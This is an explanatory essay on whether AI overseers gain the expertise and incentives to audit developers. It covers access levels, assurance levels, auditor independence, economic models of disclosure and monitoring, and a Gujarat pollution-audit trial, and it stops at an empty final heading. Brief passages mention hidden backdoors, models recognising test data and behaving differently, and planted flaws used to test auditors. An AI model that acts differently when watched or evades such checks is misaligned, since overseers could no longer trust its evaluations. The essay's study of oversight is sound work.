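# Do the people who oversee AI systems acquire the expertise and incentives to audit them?

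## What an auditor of an AI system needs to know, and where that knowledge lies

An AI audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. The developer is the company that builds and controls the system. "Overseer" here means anyone outside that company whose task is to check it: a regulator, a government institute, an auditing firm or a non-profit evaluator. Accountants, aircraft inspectors and food-testing laboratories have done comparable work for decades under settled rules. AI auditing is only a few years old, and many of its rules are still proposals.

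Before a release, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry association, uses a similar claim as an example. An outside auditor checking this claim might put a few hundred questions to the public version of the model and get only refusals. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the questions. In the last two cases, a determined user may find a way around the safeguards. To tell these possibilities apart, the auditor needs a version without the safeguards, which only the company has. The company also holds the results of its own tests, the training data, the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and the records that would show whether the auditor tested the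 same version that customers use.

The developer knows more about the system than the overseer does, which economists call an information asymmetry. This matters more when the two want different things. A developer racing competitors may accept a risk that the public, which bears part of the harm, would not. The developer then has a reason to be selective about the evidence it shows the overseer.

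### Who does the checking, and what they can insist on

Regulators have legal powers over developers. For example, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, demand documents and access to a model under threat of fines. Legal powers alone give a regulator little information about a system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on how to investigate AI incidents, treats the outside regulator as the typical investigator who has only a system's inputs and outputs, because deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. A regulator can compel that cooperation with a legal order, but must first know what to ask for.

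A government institute has public money and standing but may have no legal powers. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release because developers agree to let it.

Commercial auditors work under contract, so they see what the contract allows and can ask for more. Non-profit evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) are in much the same position. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the developer Anthropic announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September 2026, under which Accenture's evaluators are to have nearly the same access as Anthropic's employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over the evaluators who test their models.

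People disagree about which kind of overseer should do most of the work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the technology, while unsupervised private auditors would come to treat audits as a formality. They add that private auditing avoids concentrating power over AI in one institution. Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they may have an interest in this conclusion, but those organisations also have much of the practical experience.

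### Skill, access and a reason to look hard

An overseer of any kind needs three separate things, and having two of them does not make up for lacking the third.

An auditor needs skills well beyond machine learning. The Frontier Model Forum wants a cybersecurity specialist for cyber risks and a biologist for biological ones, each with a grasp of AI systems and statistics. Auditors also need to know how to design tests, because a quiz about pathogens may measure only whether a model knows what a microbiology student knows, not whether it could help make a weapon, and hacking exercises may measure skill at puzzles rather than the ability to attack real systems. They need to understand information security too, since a thief who steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards. Few organisations have all this expertise, and Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors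 and take responsibility for the whole audit. They estimate that the specialised workforce worldwide is only a few hundred full-time employees. The UK institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had between 21 and 50 people.

Auditors can have different degrees of access to an AI system. The first three rows below broadly follow *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Weights are the numbers inside a model that are set during training, and activations are the values the model computes as it processes a text.

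| Access | What the overseer can use | A question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or a version without safeguards | Does the model produce working attack code when a tester asks for it? |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, the probabilities behind each word, further training on the tester's own data | Does a dangerous ability appear after a little extra training? |
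| White-box | Full access to internals such as weights and activations, and the means to alter them | Does the model have an ability that no ordinary question brings out? |
| Employee-like | Internal tools, documents and staff | Did managers follow the company's release rules, and did anyone object? |

*AI Forensics* uses "grey-box" differently, to mean the logs and system prompts that a business holds when it deploys another company's model. Employee-like access provides a different kind of information from white-box access, rather than simply more of it. Meeting notes may show who approved a release, which the weights don't record, but even a year of notes may not reveal an ability that nobody in the company has noticed.

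A tester with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on her skill at finding the right ones. Charnock and colleagues note that such testing has been unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Deeper access reduces this dependence on skill but creates security risks for the developer. Even the word probabilities can let an outsider work out details of a model's architecture, and a leaked list of safeguard weaknesses would help an attacker.

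Auditors also need time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. NPR reported that in 2026 the biology evaluator SecureBio agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model, got four, and cut the scope of its assessment. In a few days, a team can run the tests it already has but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed.

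An overseer with skill, access and time may still not look hard for problems, or may soften the report. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), in which the British evaluation group Apollo Research made the case for its own work, says that a developer's internal checkers may go easy on a project because they do not want colleagues to think they are slowing it down. Outside auditors do not face that pressure, but they need the developer's goodwill to see the next model, and their contracts often limit what they may publish.

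### How an overseer learns what the developer knows

An auditor can learn about an AI company most quickly by hiring its former employees, who know which records exist and which tests the staff distrust. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. Many former employees also own shares in the companies they left.

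An overseer can instead test the system directly. It may rerun the developer's evaluations to check the results, which often exposes scoring mistakes or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. Or it may use its own methods, which can expose something the developer didn't think to look for. The Frontier Model Forum treats these as different services, which is reasonable because even a perfect replication of a badly chosen test doesn't fix the choice of test.

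An auditor can learn things from documents and interviews that testing cannot show. A reviewer who reads an evaluation's design can spot a gap before anyone runs the evaluation, but will miss errors that arise only when it is run. Interviews help establish whether people follow the written procedure. A regulator can also legally demand information. A private auditor cannot, but Brundage and colleagues propose that it should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses a request without justification, and they cite financial auditing standards as precedent.

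Most overseers start with what the developer chooses to report, and many go no further. The main document is the system card, which describes a new model's properties and risks and often mentions outside tests with little detail about their methods. Sometimes a developer offers an assurance in place of evidence. Charnock and colleagues record, for instance, that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an attestation is informative if true, but the evaluator can't use it to check whether it is.

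### How much an audit leaves on trust

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The most useful way to compare the levels is by what the auditor still has to take on trust at each one.

At limited assurance (AAL-1), a small team spends a few weeks, or at most a few months, on one system. It queries several versions, can turn off the safety filters, and receives some internal documents and signed statements from staff. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. The team must take the company's word for almost everything else, including that staff do what the documents describe and that nobody is hiding anything. Its findings about one system may also not hold for the rest of the company. Auditors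 who find that a public product is well guarded learn little about an internal research model with wider permissions and fewer controls.

Auditors at moderate assurance (AAL-2) spend months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments, and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. They also read the unredacted safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. They should be able to detect carelessness and cherry-picked results this way, but they still assume that the parts they sampled resemble the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

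A high-assurance audit (AAL-3) covers the whole company for several years. Auditors get white-box access to every model and may examine any decision. They also monitor how the company uses its computing hardware, to detect any large secret training run. The assurance depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

Very high assurance (AAL-4) is modeled on arms-control inspection and assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can. It calls for unannounced visits, separate audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers and hardware that produces a signed record of its own state. It still assumes that nobody has found an evasion technique or cryptographic flaw that the scheme's designers did not know about.

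The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the upper two levels several million dollars a year. It calls these estimates very uncertain.

Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice based on their survey of the field in December 2025. They found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, or black-box access at best. Assessments were single snapshots, mostly of models and seldom of the companies behind them. They thought METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage was among the first audits to reach AAL-1. They concede that an engagement at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

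The paper's summary describes the two upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, as not yet feasible, but its main text calls AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and only AAL-4 "infeasible". An auditor at these levels must be confident that she has seen everything important. This seems to be the hardest obstacle, since someone can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would settle a question is often what the company most needs to protect. A finding can also go out of date within moments if an engineer disables a safety feature.

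Technical remedies exist in early form. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that let two parties run a test without revealing their secrets to each other, had worked only with small models outside commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, needed too much computation. The paper's guess was early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if large investments began soon. The paper also mentions that auditors could aid continuous monitoring by working inside the company with an employee's access, as US regulators arrange for the largest banks and for nuclear plants.

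### Independence, and who pays

Brundage and colleagues define an independent auditor as a third party free from commercial or political influence. A company's internal audit department does not qualify, however separate it is from the product teams. Most of the detailed rules on independence come from finance. Lead auditors may not own shares in the company they audit, the audit firm may not sell it consulting services, and people who move between the two must wait out a cooling-off period. The audit firm should also not depend on one client for much of its income. Other fields often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, which could be hard to meet with so few leading AI developers to audit.

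Auditors can have ties to AI companies other than payment. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, as NPR reported. It also shares a building with some of the companies' staff.

Under an "auditee pays" arrangement, the audited party chooses its auditor and pays the fee. A contract can make the fee the same whatever the auditor finds, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but the auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The alternatives that Brundage and colleagues list include payment by insurers, by business customers, from a fund that a regulator administers, or from a levy on the whole industry. They urge a move away from direct financial dependence but do not recommend a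 specific replacement because, they say, there is little empirical evidence about how the alternatives perform. The one exception they cite is a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

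## When an overseer has reason to learn: the economic theory

Economists treat an auditor's expertise as an investment. She pays for training, tools and specialists before the audit begins, and gets the money back only if the extra knowledge changes what she finds and somebody rewards her for finding it. This section covers the theory of when that happens, and when the developer's interests make it more or less likely.

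### What expertise is worth, and to whom

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system has a 5% chance of having a serious flaw. An auditor with ordinary skills would find the flaw 20% of the time, and one who had studied this kind of system would find it 70% of the time. A missed flaw does 1,000 units of harm, a flaw found in time does none, and the learning costs 10 units per audit. Expertise adds 2.5 percentage points (0.05 × 0.5) to the chance that an audit finds a flaw. The public therefore avoids 25 units of harm on average, for an outlay of 10.

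Suppose that the auditor bears only a tenth of the harm, through legal liability and damage to her reputation. Learning then saves her only 2.5, so she won't pay 10 for it. Now suppose that the auditee pays for the audit, and that each additional flaw she reports costs her 100 in lost business. The extra flaws she expects to find if she learns would cost her 0.025 × 100 = 2.5, which cancels the saving. She then has no reason to learn even if the training is free, so a government subsidy for it would achieve nothing. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a harsher version of this problem in anti-corruption work, where the person under scrutiny can credibly threaten to retaliate against a likely whistleblower.

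A regulator could respond with back-checks, in which a second team independently re-examines a sample of the auditor's work, as in the field experiment with pollution auditors in India. If back-checks expose a fifth of the flaws the auditor misses, and she is penalized 2,000 for each one exposed, learning cuts her expected penalties by 0.025 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 10. This is exactly what learning costs, so any larger penalty gives her a reason to learn.

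| The auditor's position | Her gain from learning, per audit | Does she pay 10 to learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Bears all the harm, as the public does | 25 | Yes |
| Bears a tenth of the harm | 2.5 | No |
| Also loses 100 in business per extra flaw reported | 0 | No |
| Also pays 2,000 per exposed miss | 10 | Breaks even |

The penalty also raises the fee an auditor must charge. Even a trained auditor misses 30% of flaws, so she expects to pay 6 in penalties per audit, and she will leave the market unless her fee covers that and the 10 for training. The back-checkers also need enough expertise to recognise what she missed, so the same problem of acquiring expertise arises for them, although a regulator that examines only a sample can concentrate its few specialists on that sample.

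The example also treats training as a cost that recurs with each audit. If the same training served ten audits, it would cost 1 per audit, and the auditor who bears a tenth of the harm would buy it, as long as her findings did not drive away clients. Auditors of company accounts can spread the cost of their training over hundreds of clients, but auditors of frontier AI have only a few possible clients, and much of what they learn about one generation of models may not apply to the next.

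### What a developer's unsupported word conveys

An overseer could try to save the cost of learning by asking the developer. How much it hears depends on the divergence of interests, meaning the difference between what the developer would choose and what would be best for the public. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, set out the standard model. An informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes a decision that affects both. The message costs nothing and the receiver can't check it, so economists call it cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum, repaired mistakes in the proof; the theorem stands.)

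In the textbook case, a system's safety is a number from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe), with every value equally likely. The overseer chooses how much freedom to allow the system, also as a number, and wants it to equal the system's safety. The developer wants slightly more freedom than that, by a fixed amount called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom allowed and the freedom that side wanted.

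Exact reports can't be credible here. If the overseer believed them, a developer with a bias of 0.05 and a system at 0.40 would report 0.45. The overseer would learn to subtract 0.05, the developer would add more, and the reports would stop being informative. Reports of broad classes can be credible because moving up a class brings a bigger increase in freedom than the developer wants. At a bias of 0.05, the most informative equilibrium has three classes, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. The overseer sets the system's freedom at the midpoint of the reported class, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A developer whose system is exactly at the upper boundary wants about 0.52, which is as far from 0.30 as from 0.73, so it gains nothing by claiming the safer class. A developer whose system is in the middle class, below that boundary, prefers to report truthfully.

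The classes get wider towards the safe end. An admission of danger is therefore fairly precise, since the developer has no reason to make it falsely. The assurance "this system is safe" is much less precise, because it covers more than half of all systems.

At a bias of 0.05, the overseer's decision still has an average squared error of 0.0159 after it hears the report, compared with 0.0833 with no report at all. As the bias grows, the number of classes shrinks. At 0.25 or more only one class remains, so the developer's report conveys nothing and the error returns to 0.0833. An overseer that could find out the truth itself would remove all of this error, so its expertise is worth about five times as much at a bias of 0.25 as at 0.05. On this reasoning, the overseers who most distrust a developer have the most to gain from learning.

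Partial knowledge is worth less than this comparison suggests, because an overseer that learns a little may get less information from the developer. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) gives the receiver an imperfect signal of its own and finds that this can make the sender's report less informative.

A developer with more to hide will also work harder to hide it, which weakens the overseer's incentive to learn. In the auditing example, suppose that concealment cuts the trained auditor's detection rate from 70% to 35%, while the untrained rate stays at 20%. Learning now prevents only 0.05 × 0.15 × 1,000 = 7.5 units of harm. Since it costs 10, it isn't worthwhile even for the public unless the trained rate is at least 40%. If the same divergence of interests also made flaws twice as common, learning would prevent 15 units of harm and be worth its cost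 again. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger. It suggests that access and expertise support each other, since a legal right to inspect the system makes hiding harder and so raises the value of an inspector who knows where to look.

The model assumes a single conversation in which both sides know the bias and there is no penalty for lying. Real developers deal with the same overseers repeatedly and may face penalties for false statements, which should make their reports more informative than the model predicts. The model also assumes that the sender knows the truth, but an AI developer often doesn't know how safe its system is, so even an honest report would leave something for an expert overseer to discover.

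### Evidence the overseer can verify

A developer can also offer evidence that the overseer can check, such as authenticated test logs. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with research on this kind of verifiable disclosure, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in separate papers in 1981. In their models, the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

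Under these rules, the overseer can infer a low score from a developer's silence. Suppose that every developer has run a safety test with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that the overseer knows this, and that each developer wants to look as safe as possible. If nobody disclosed a score, the overseer would assume the average, 50. Every developer above 50 would then publish. The overseer would assume 25 for those still silent, so everyone above 25 would publish too, and so on down to the bottom. Economists call this unravelling. The overseer learns every score and needs only to be able to read and authenticate them.

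Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops if the overseer cannot tell whether the evidence exists. Suppose only half of developers have run the test, for reasons unrelated to how they would score. A silent developer may have a bad score or no score, so the overseer can't assume the worst. Developers who scored above about 41 publish, and those who scored lower stay silent, as do those who never ran the test. If 90% had run it, only scores below about 24 would go unpublished. A rule that makes developers run a named test, or at least state whether they ran it, can therefore bring out information even if it doesn't require them to publish bad results.

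AI developers can also avoid running a test they expect to fail, an option that Dye's model leaves out. The overseer also needs to know which tests a careful developer would have run. Without that knowledge, it can't treat a developer's silence as evidence against the developer, as Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do. So an overseer with verifiable evidence needs less expertise, but still needs some.

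Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) extend this in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* by asking what a regulator could achieve with black-box access alone. In their scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence whose value depends on how its system performs on test data. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider that knows its system breaks the rule expects to lose money and stays out, while a provider that complies expects a profit.

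They prove that such a scheme exists only if no mixture of non-compliant systems counts as compliant and the set of non-compliant results includes its own boundary. This rules out some natural requirements. Suppose a rule requires at least 70% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90% and 60%, and another scores 60% and 90%, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random scores 75% for both groups and passes without improving either model. Checklists that combine several requirements often have this weakness. The result also assumes that providers act rationally and know their own systems, and that the test data resemble real use. A developer that could recognise the test data and behave differently would undermine the scheme, and noticing this would require technical skill.

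### Why an evaluator who disagrees may look harder

So far the overseer's reason to learn has come from money or from the harm it bears. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) shows that honest disagreement can also give someone a reason to learn. In its model, an adviser gathers evidence for a decision-maker. Both want the decision to match the facts, but they start with different beliefs about the facts, and each knows the other's opinion. The adviser chooses how hard to search, and he can withhold evidence but not falsify it.

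An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker expects the evidence to prove him right and bring her decision closer to his view. Che and Kartik call this reason to search the persuasion motive. The decision-maker also suspects that he would hide evidence against his opinion, so she moves away from his view when he reports finding no evidence. He searches harder to avoid this effect, which they call prejudice.

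The first effect is easy to calculate if the decision-maker sees whatever the adviser finds. Suppose the uncertainty about the facts has a variance of 1 and the evidence is equally noisy. An adviser who agrees with the decision-maker gains 0.5 from obtaining evidence, because it halves the uncertainty. If their opinions differ by 1, the evidence also halves the disagreement. The adviser cares about the square of the disagreement, which falls from 1 to 0.25. This adds 0.75 to his gain, for a total of 1.25, so he has two and a half times as much reason to search as an adviser who agrees.

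But an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker also hides some of what he finds when his search is private. Che and Kartik prove that when the disagreement is small enough, his extra effort outweighs this loss, so a decision-maker who can choose should pick an adviser who disagrees with her at least slightly. A difference of preferences is less useful than a difference of opinion, because an adviser who merely wants a different outcome doesn't expect the facts to support him. He therefore has no persuasion motive, though he still wants to avoid prejudice.

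This is some reason to use evaluators who think AI is more dangerous than its developers do, and many people in the field fit that description. Such an evaluator has reason to search hard for dangerous abilities, but it may not report reassuring results, so the public should be somewhat wary of its silence. The paper also finds that an adviser makes less effort if he is given the decision himself, because he no longer has anyone to persuade. A regulator that automatically adopts an auditor's verdict may therefore get a less thorough investigation than one that insists on being convinced.

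Che and Kartik assume that the adviser alone decides how much evidence to gather. But AI evaluators can search only as far as the developer gives them access. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can also pick one that shares its optimism.

### Bounties, refundable payments and fixed procedures

Governments might pay auditors directly for finding flaws. In the running example, a bounty of 400 per flaw would cover the cost of learning, since 0.025 × 400 = 10, if we ignore the auditor's other gains and losses. But this assumes that the flaw exists with probability 5% whoever the auditor is. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models AI companies that adjust to their auditors, and in that model the bounty fails.

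In the model, auditors choose between high and low quality. A high-quality auditor detects unsafe development 60% of the time but earns 1 unit less than a low-quality one, which detects nothing. Companies can tell the two apart, although the government can't, and many behave safely only when they face a high-quality auditor. Under a bounty, a high-quality auditor that deters a company has nothing to report, so it collects no bounty and ends up 1 unit worse off. In simulations where 50 auditors and 50 companies copy whatever works for their peers, auditors learn not to invest in quality and companies in the risky range stay unsafe.

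The paper proposes "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every auditor, say 1.2 units per company, and takes the money back if it later finds that the auditor let an unsafe company through. A good auditor whose company behaves safely keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 units ahead. A poor auditor faces an unsafe company, fails to detect it and loses the payment. Good auditing is therefore more profitable, and many auditors in the simulations invest in it, although some still become complacent after companies have behaved well for a while.

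If companies cut corners whatever the auditor does, a good auditor keeps its payment only 36% of the time and loses money, so it gives up. Bova and colleagues consider this an advantage because, in their model, it happens mainly where risks are low and society would prefer fast development. They find that a government inspectorate with the same detection rate prevents more unsafe behaviour but also slows far more companies that should go ahead. However, if much of the harm falls on outsiders, over-regulation becomes a minor concern, and the public would want to slow some of the companies that auditors fail to deter.

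Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from a similar point but reach a different view of bounties. They study one AI model that solves problems and another that audits it, but the arithmetic of their basic game also applies to companies. The game is in balance when the offender gains nothing by switching between behaving and misbehaving, and the auditor gains nothing by switching between checking and not checking. Suppose a check costs the auditor 1, a catch earns it 10 and there is no extra penalty for false alarms. Checking then breaks even when 10% of cases involve misconduct, so misconduct settles at that rate. Doubling the gap between the offender's reward and its punishment halves the checking but leaves misconduct at 10%. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch to 20 lowers misconduct to 5%. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues warn that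 behaviour may not settle at this balance in practice.

So a bounty helps in the game of Agarwal and colleagues but does nothing in *Both eyes open*. The difference seems to be what the offender knows. In the game, the offender can't see whether a check is coming, while the companies in *Both eyes open* see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. AI developers often choose their auditors, negotiate the scope of the work and answer the auditors' questions, so they probably have a good idea of the auditors' quality, which favours the vigilant payment over the bounty.

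But the vigilant payment works only if the government later discovers that an auditor missed something. This takes the same ability as a back-check, and the paper says that governments would need a strong capacity to monitor AI companies. An auditor that missed a flaw would keep its money if the flaw never caused a visible incident. The payment's benefits are also smaller with ten companies than with fifty, and there are fewer than ten at the frontier.

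Governments can also require a minimum amount of auditing in every engagement, a rule that Gao and Zhang (2017) model in *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality*. Their auditor first invests in expertise, then negotiates a fee, and then assesses how risky the client is and decides how much work to do. If the audit fails, the courts may make her pay for the loss. When she knows she won't have to pay, she does only the minimum, so the rule makes her do work she would otherwise skip. But if she expects to pay, she would already put her effort where she saw risk, and the rule makes her spend time where she sees little risk.

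The second effect lowers the value of expertise. An auditor who must follow the same procedures whatever she thinks of the risk gains less from being able to judge it, and Gao and Zhang prove that she acquires less of that ability as the standard tightens. Tighter standards improve audit quality while existing auditors keep their skills. Once auditors have had time to cut their training, quality can fall below its original level while fees rise. Gao and Zhang cite the first major standard from the US audit regulator, which required so much detailed testing of companies' financial controls that the regulator later removed many of the requirements and conceded that they could encourage a checklist approach.

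The running example shows a simpler version of this trade-off. Suppose a mandatory checklist lets an untrained auditor find 55% of flaws instead of 20%, while a trained one still finds 70%. An auditor who would never have trained becomes much better. But for an auditor who bears the whole harm, training now adds only 15 percentage points, worth 7.5. That is less than its cost of 10, so she stops training and her detection rate falls from 70% to 55%.

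Gao and Zhang find that the best standard is tighter when auditors' incentives are worse and looser when the work is complex. AI auditing has both features, which pull in opposite directions, so the model yields no simple recommendation. They also show that auditors invest more in expertise when liability is more effective and when they have more power to negotiate their fees. Auditors have already paid for their training when the fee negotiation starts, so a client with a strong bargaining position can refuse to cover that cost. Kokotajlo's remark that AI companies hold all the bargaining power suggests that AI evaluators would struggle to recover it. Gao and Zhang also assume that the client hires the auditor on behalf of investors and wants to know the truth, which is too optimistic for AI auditing because a developer may prefer not to know.

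### Why checking weakens as systems improve

Auditors who learn by finding flaws also have fewer to find as systems improve. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 for people who check AI output, calling it the "human-AI contracting paradox". *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, explains that more reliable AI makes it harder and more costly to motivate people to oversee it.

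Suppose checking an answer costs a reviewer $1 of effort and raises her chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points. If 10% of answers contain an error, she catches one extra error for every 20 answers she checks, so a bonus must be at least $20 per error found to make checking worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, she catches one extra error for every 2,000 answers, and the bonus must be at least $2,000.

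A larger bonus for each error found needn't cost the employer more on average, because the bonus is larger only when errors are rarer, so he pays it less often. His costs rise when he can see only whether the final answer was right, and not whether the reviewer corrected it. He must then pay the $20 or $2,000 bonus for every right answer, although nearly all answers are right without any checking. At the lower error rate, he pays almost $2,000 per answer for $1 of effort.

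Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this problem is general. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to one over the error rate, so it rises at least a hundredfold as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. Other payment formulas that depend only on accuracy, including random spot checks, may slow this growth but can't stop it. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the minimum payment they derive for such formulas triples over the same range.

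Their proof assumes that the employer can withhold pay but cannot fine the reviewer. Fines could partly solve the problem, but they too must grow as flaws become rarer. In the auditing example, if the probability of a flaw fell from 5% to 0.5%, the penalty per exposed miss would have to rise from 2,000 to 20,000, and a small auditing firm might go bankrupt before it paid. If the harm from each flaw stayed at 1,000, learning would then be worth only 2.5 to the public, and less checking could be the right response to safer systems. But more capable systems may fail less often and do more damage when they fail. If each of the rarer flaws did 10,000 units of harm, learning would still be worth 25, but the auditor would have only a tenth as many findings to show for it.

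Yin and colleagues propose adding errors on purpose. The employer makes the AI tool give a wrong answer in, say, 5% of cases and pays the reviewer $40 for each one she corrects. Checking then earns her an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $40 = $1 per answer, enough to cover her effort, however rarely the tool fails on its own. The planted errors must resemble the tool's natural mistakes, and she must not be able to tell the two apart.

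Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, worked out the general principle before the question arose for AI tools. In his opening example, a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without looking, and if she pays him the same whatever he says, he won't look either. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob can be sure of his wage only by counting. Airport security agencies similarly superimpose images of bombs on the X-ray screens that inspectors watch.

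Rahman's formal version has an owner, a worker and a monitor whose effort costs him $1. Suppose the owner secretly tells the worker to shirk 5% of the time. The owner pays the monitor about $1.05 for correctly reporting work, $20 for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report. A monitor who never looks and gives the same answer every day earns $1 on average. One who looks earns $2 on average, and the extra dollar just covers his effort. If the owner told the worker to shirk only 1% of the time, the business would suffer less damage, but the owner would have to pay the monitor $100 for each correct report of shirking.

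The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor which days are tests. It also fails if the worker or the monitor gives the secret instructions, so it needs a separate principal whom both can trust to pay. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, is more pessimistic. He considers a chain of monitors who care only about money and can each strike a corrupt bargain with the next. He concludes that "no one" will guard the guardians if rewards and punishments have an upper limit.

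An overseer could test AI auditors with planted flaws, as researchers have done with language models, but it needs someone to plant them. The developer has the access and the skill, but it is in the position of the worker in Rahman's model and has a reason to warn a friendly auditor or to plant only flaws that are easy to find. A regulator that planted its own flaws would need white-box access to the model and people who know how to alter it, which is much of the expertise it hoped to get from the auditor. And a regulator can plant only the kinds of flaw it already knows about, so the payments reward an auditor for finding those and give her little reason to look for kinds that nobody has seen yet.

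## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: a trial of who chooses and pays the auditor

In theory, an auditor who depends on her client's goodwill looks less hard for problems and reports fewer of those she finds. This is difficult to test, because companies that pick strict auditors probably differ in other ways from those that pick lenient ones. Writers on AI auditing therefore look to older industries for evidence, and the best of it comes from a two-year randomised trial of factories in Gujarat, western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Some factories kept hiring their own auditors, while others had to accept an auditor they neither chose nor paid.

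### The old system

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent its report to the factory and the regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had four members with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and they had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports, and it could cut off the water and electricity of a factory that filed no report.

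The price of an audit suggests that these rules achieved little. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Auditors and factories said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees, and factories that stayed under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them only briefly. Factory owners went to court to abolish the scheme, arguing that the regulator never followed up on the reports, but they lost.

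### What the researchers changed

The trial covered all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions subject to this kind of audit. In 2009, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. They also arranged back-checks of a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000,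 which kept the average at 45,000.

Duflo and colleagues compare the back-checks to Rahman's idea of secretly creating problems for a monitor to find. Emissions in Gujarat vary enough on their own that an auditor who doesn't visit the plant can't reliably guess the right number, so nobody had to create problems there.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked some control factories, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups. They picked these control factories partly to include audit firms that worked under both systems, so the results may not describe the old market exactly.

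### Honest reports from the same firms

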